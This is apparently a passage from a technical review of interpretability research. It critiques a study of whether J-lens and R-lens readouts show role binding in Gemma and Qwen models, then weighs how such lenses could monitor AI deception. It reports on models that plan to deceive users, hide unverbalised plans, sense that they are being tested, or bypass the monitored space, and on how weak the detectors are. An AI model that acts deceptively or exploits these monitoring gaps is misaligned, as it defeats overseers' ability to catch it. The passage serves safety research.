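| Gemma-3-27B-IT, target noun | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |
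| Gemma-3-27B-IT, last token | 0.990 | 0.991 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points when the researchers removed the words at the target noun, but they found no role-specific damage in the other two models. The Gemma result held up with a second J-lens and with an R-lens. *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) describes the R-lens as a J-lens with small changes to how gradients pass back through the network, which give clearer readings in early layers. Dawlah and colleagues say in one passage that the R-lens organises its directions by relation, but it lists vocabulary tokens, as the J-lens does. Getting the same result with the R-lens makes it less likely that the result is an accident of one lens, but it doesn't test a different kind of description.

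Gemma-3-12B had a deficit of 0.273 at the target noun, almost as large as the bigger Gemma's. The researchers set this result aside because accuracy on the profession question fell too, so the two questions no longer met their requirement of similar difficulty. The result therefore can't show whether there was damage, which leaves Qwen as the only model with a usable negative result at the noun.

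The requirement is hard to understand. According to the paper, a model's unedited accuracies on the two questions must be within 0.02 of each other. Those accuracies shouldn't depend on which token the researchers edit later, yet Qwen and Gemma-3-12B each pass at one token and fail at the other. For Gemma-3-27B-IT, the paper reports accuracy "holding at 0.920" on professions, against 0.990 on roles before the edit. If 0.920 was the unedited accuracy, this model should have failed too. If it was the accuracy after the edit, accuracy on professions must have fallen by at least five points, so "holding" understates the drop.

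Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether size or instruction tuning explains the positive result, because Gemma-3-27B-IT differs from the smaller Gemma in both. If the excluded result is real, neither is necessary for a positive result. They also argue that the positive result proves the test can detect binding, so the negative ones are genuine. This doesn't follow for other models, which may look up the noun at an earlier layer and no longer use its state by the time of the edit.

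Removing J-space damages the answers about roles even in a model whose J-space doesn't reveal the role, possibly because the model needs something else at the noun to look up a role that it stores elsewhere. In the sentences that begin "The doctor", the state at "doctor" can't contain the role, so any damage there must have a cause of this kind. Separate results for targets in first and second position would show how much of the 25-point fall this explains.

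### How to strengthen the test

The most useful addition, which Dawlah and colleagues propose themselves, would be to replace the whole state at the edited token with the state from the sentence with the opposite roles. If the model's answer doesn't change, no smaller edit at that token and layer can be expected to change it, so a negative result there means little. The target would have to come second, since a target that comes first has the same state in both sentences. Running this check at several layers would also show where each model still uses the noun. Removing J-space at those layers would then be a fair test, and including the base version of Gemma-3-27B would separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning.

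The timing of the question also matters. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after different questions. When the question was about the tense of the passage, "past" appeared in the lens while the model read it. When the model only had to predict the next word, "past" never appeared, although the prediction had the right tense. Dawlah and colleagues put their question after the sentence, so the states they read can't reflect it, and they tested whether a model lists roles without being asked. Asking "Who treated someone?" first might bring the role into J-space, perhaps just by making "doctor" stronger than "lawyer" at the full stop.

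The same issue affects monitoring. Keeping track of who is deceiving whom helps a model that is planning something, but it has no such use in the test sentences, which are isolated statements about third parties.

### What a monitor can learn from a list of words

A list works best for questions about whether a concept is present. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appear in the lens while a model repeats a statement. They appeared much more often than usual when an unmodified model repeated a false fact, but not when a prompt was written to make the model accept it. It is reasonably clear what "false" refers to when the prompt contains one disputed fact, but with several, a researcher would have to work out which one the model rejects.

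Even telling whether a concept is present can be hard. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used words from the Jacobian lens to predict when a model would produce a marker linked to awareness of being tested. It scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.717 with an extended set of words and 0.531 with Anthropic's readout. With the extended set, the AUC ranged from 0.516 to 0.821 across the benchmarks.

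*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, says the lens is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and predicts many false positives in monitoring for hidden deception. A commenter on the review tested whether the lens could detect a model silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. The lens is worth adding only if it improves on reading the transcript, and this evidence suggests the improvement may be small.

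The list of concepts can still be useful without roles when the transcript is available. Suppose that in one of 1,000 conversations the model plans to deceive the user, and in 20 others the user tries to deceive the model. A monitor that responds to "deceive" in 90% of both kinds, and never otherwise, would flag about 19 conversations. Only about one flag in 20 would involve a deceptive model, but reviewers would read 19 conversations instead of 1,000, and they could often tell from the text who was deceiving whom. Automatically shutting the model down at every flag would be a mistake about 95% of the time.

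Other words on the list may also hint at the roles. In a model that Gurnee and colleagues had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". A monitor could learn from examples which words tend to accompany which roles, but these would be correlations. The lens might show the same words for a model that had detected a trick as for one that was planning it.

The hardest case for a monitor is a plan that the model hasn't expressed in the text, because the reviewer then can't recover the roles by reading. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that watching J-space is enough here, and they warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses J-space, or could depend on a concept with no single-token name. Propositional probes can recover some relations from the whole state, but a researcher who wanted to use them on the original pair would need probes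 for the two parties and for the act of deceiving, and a tested way of matching each party to its role.
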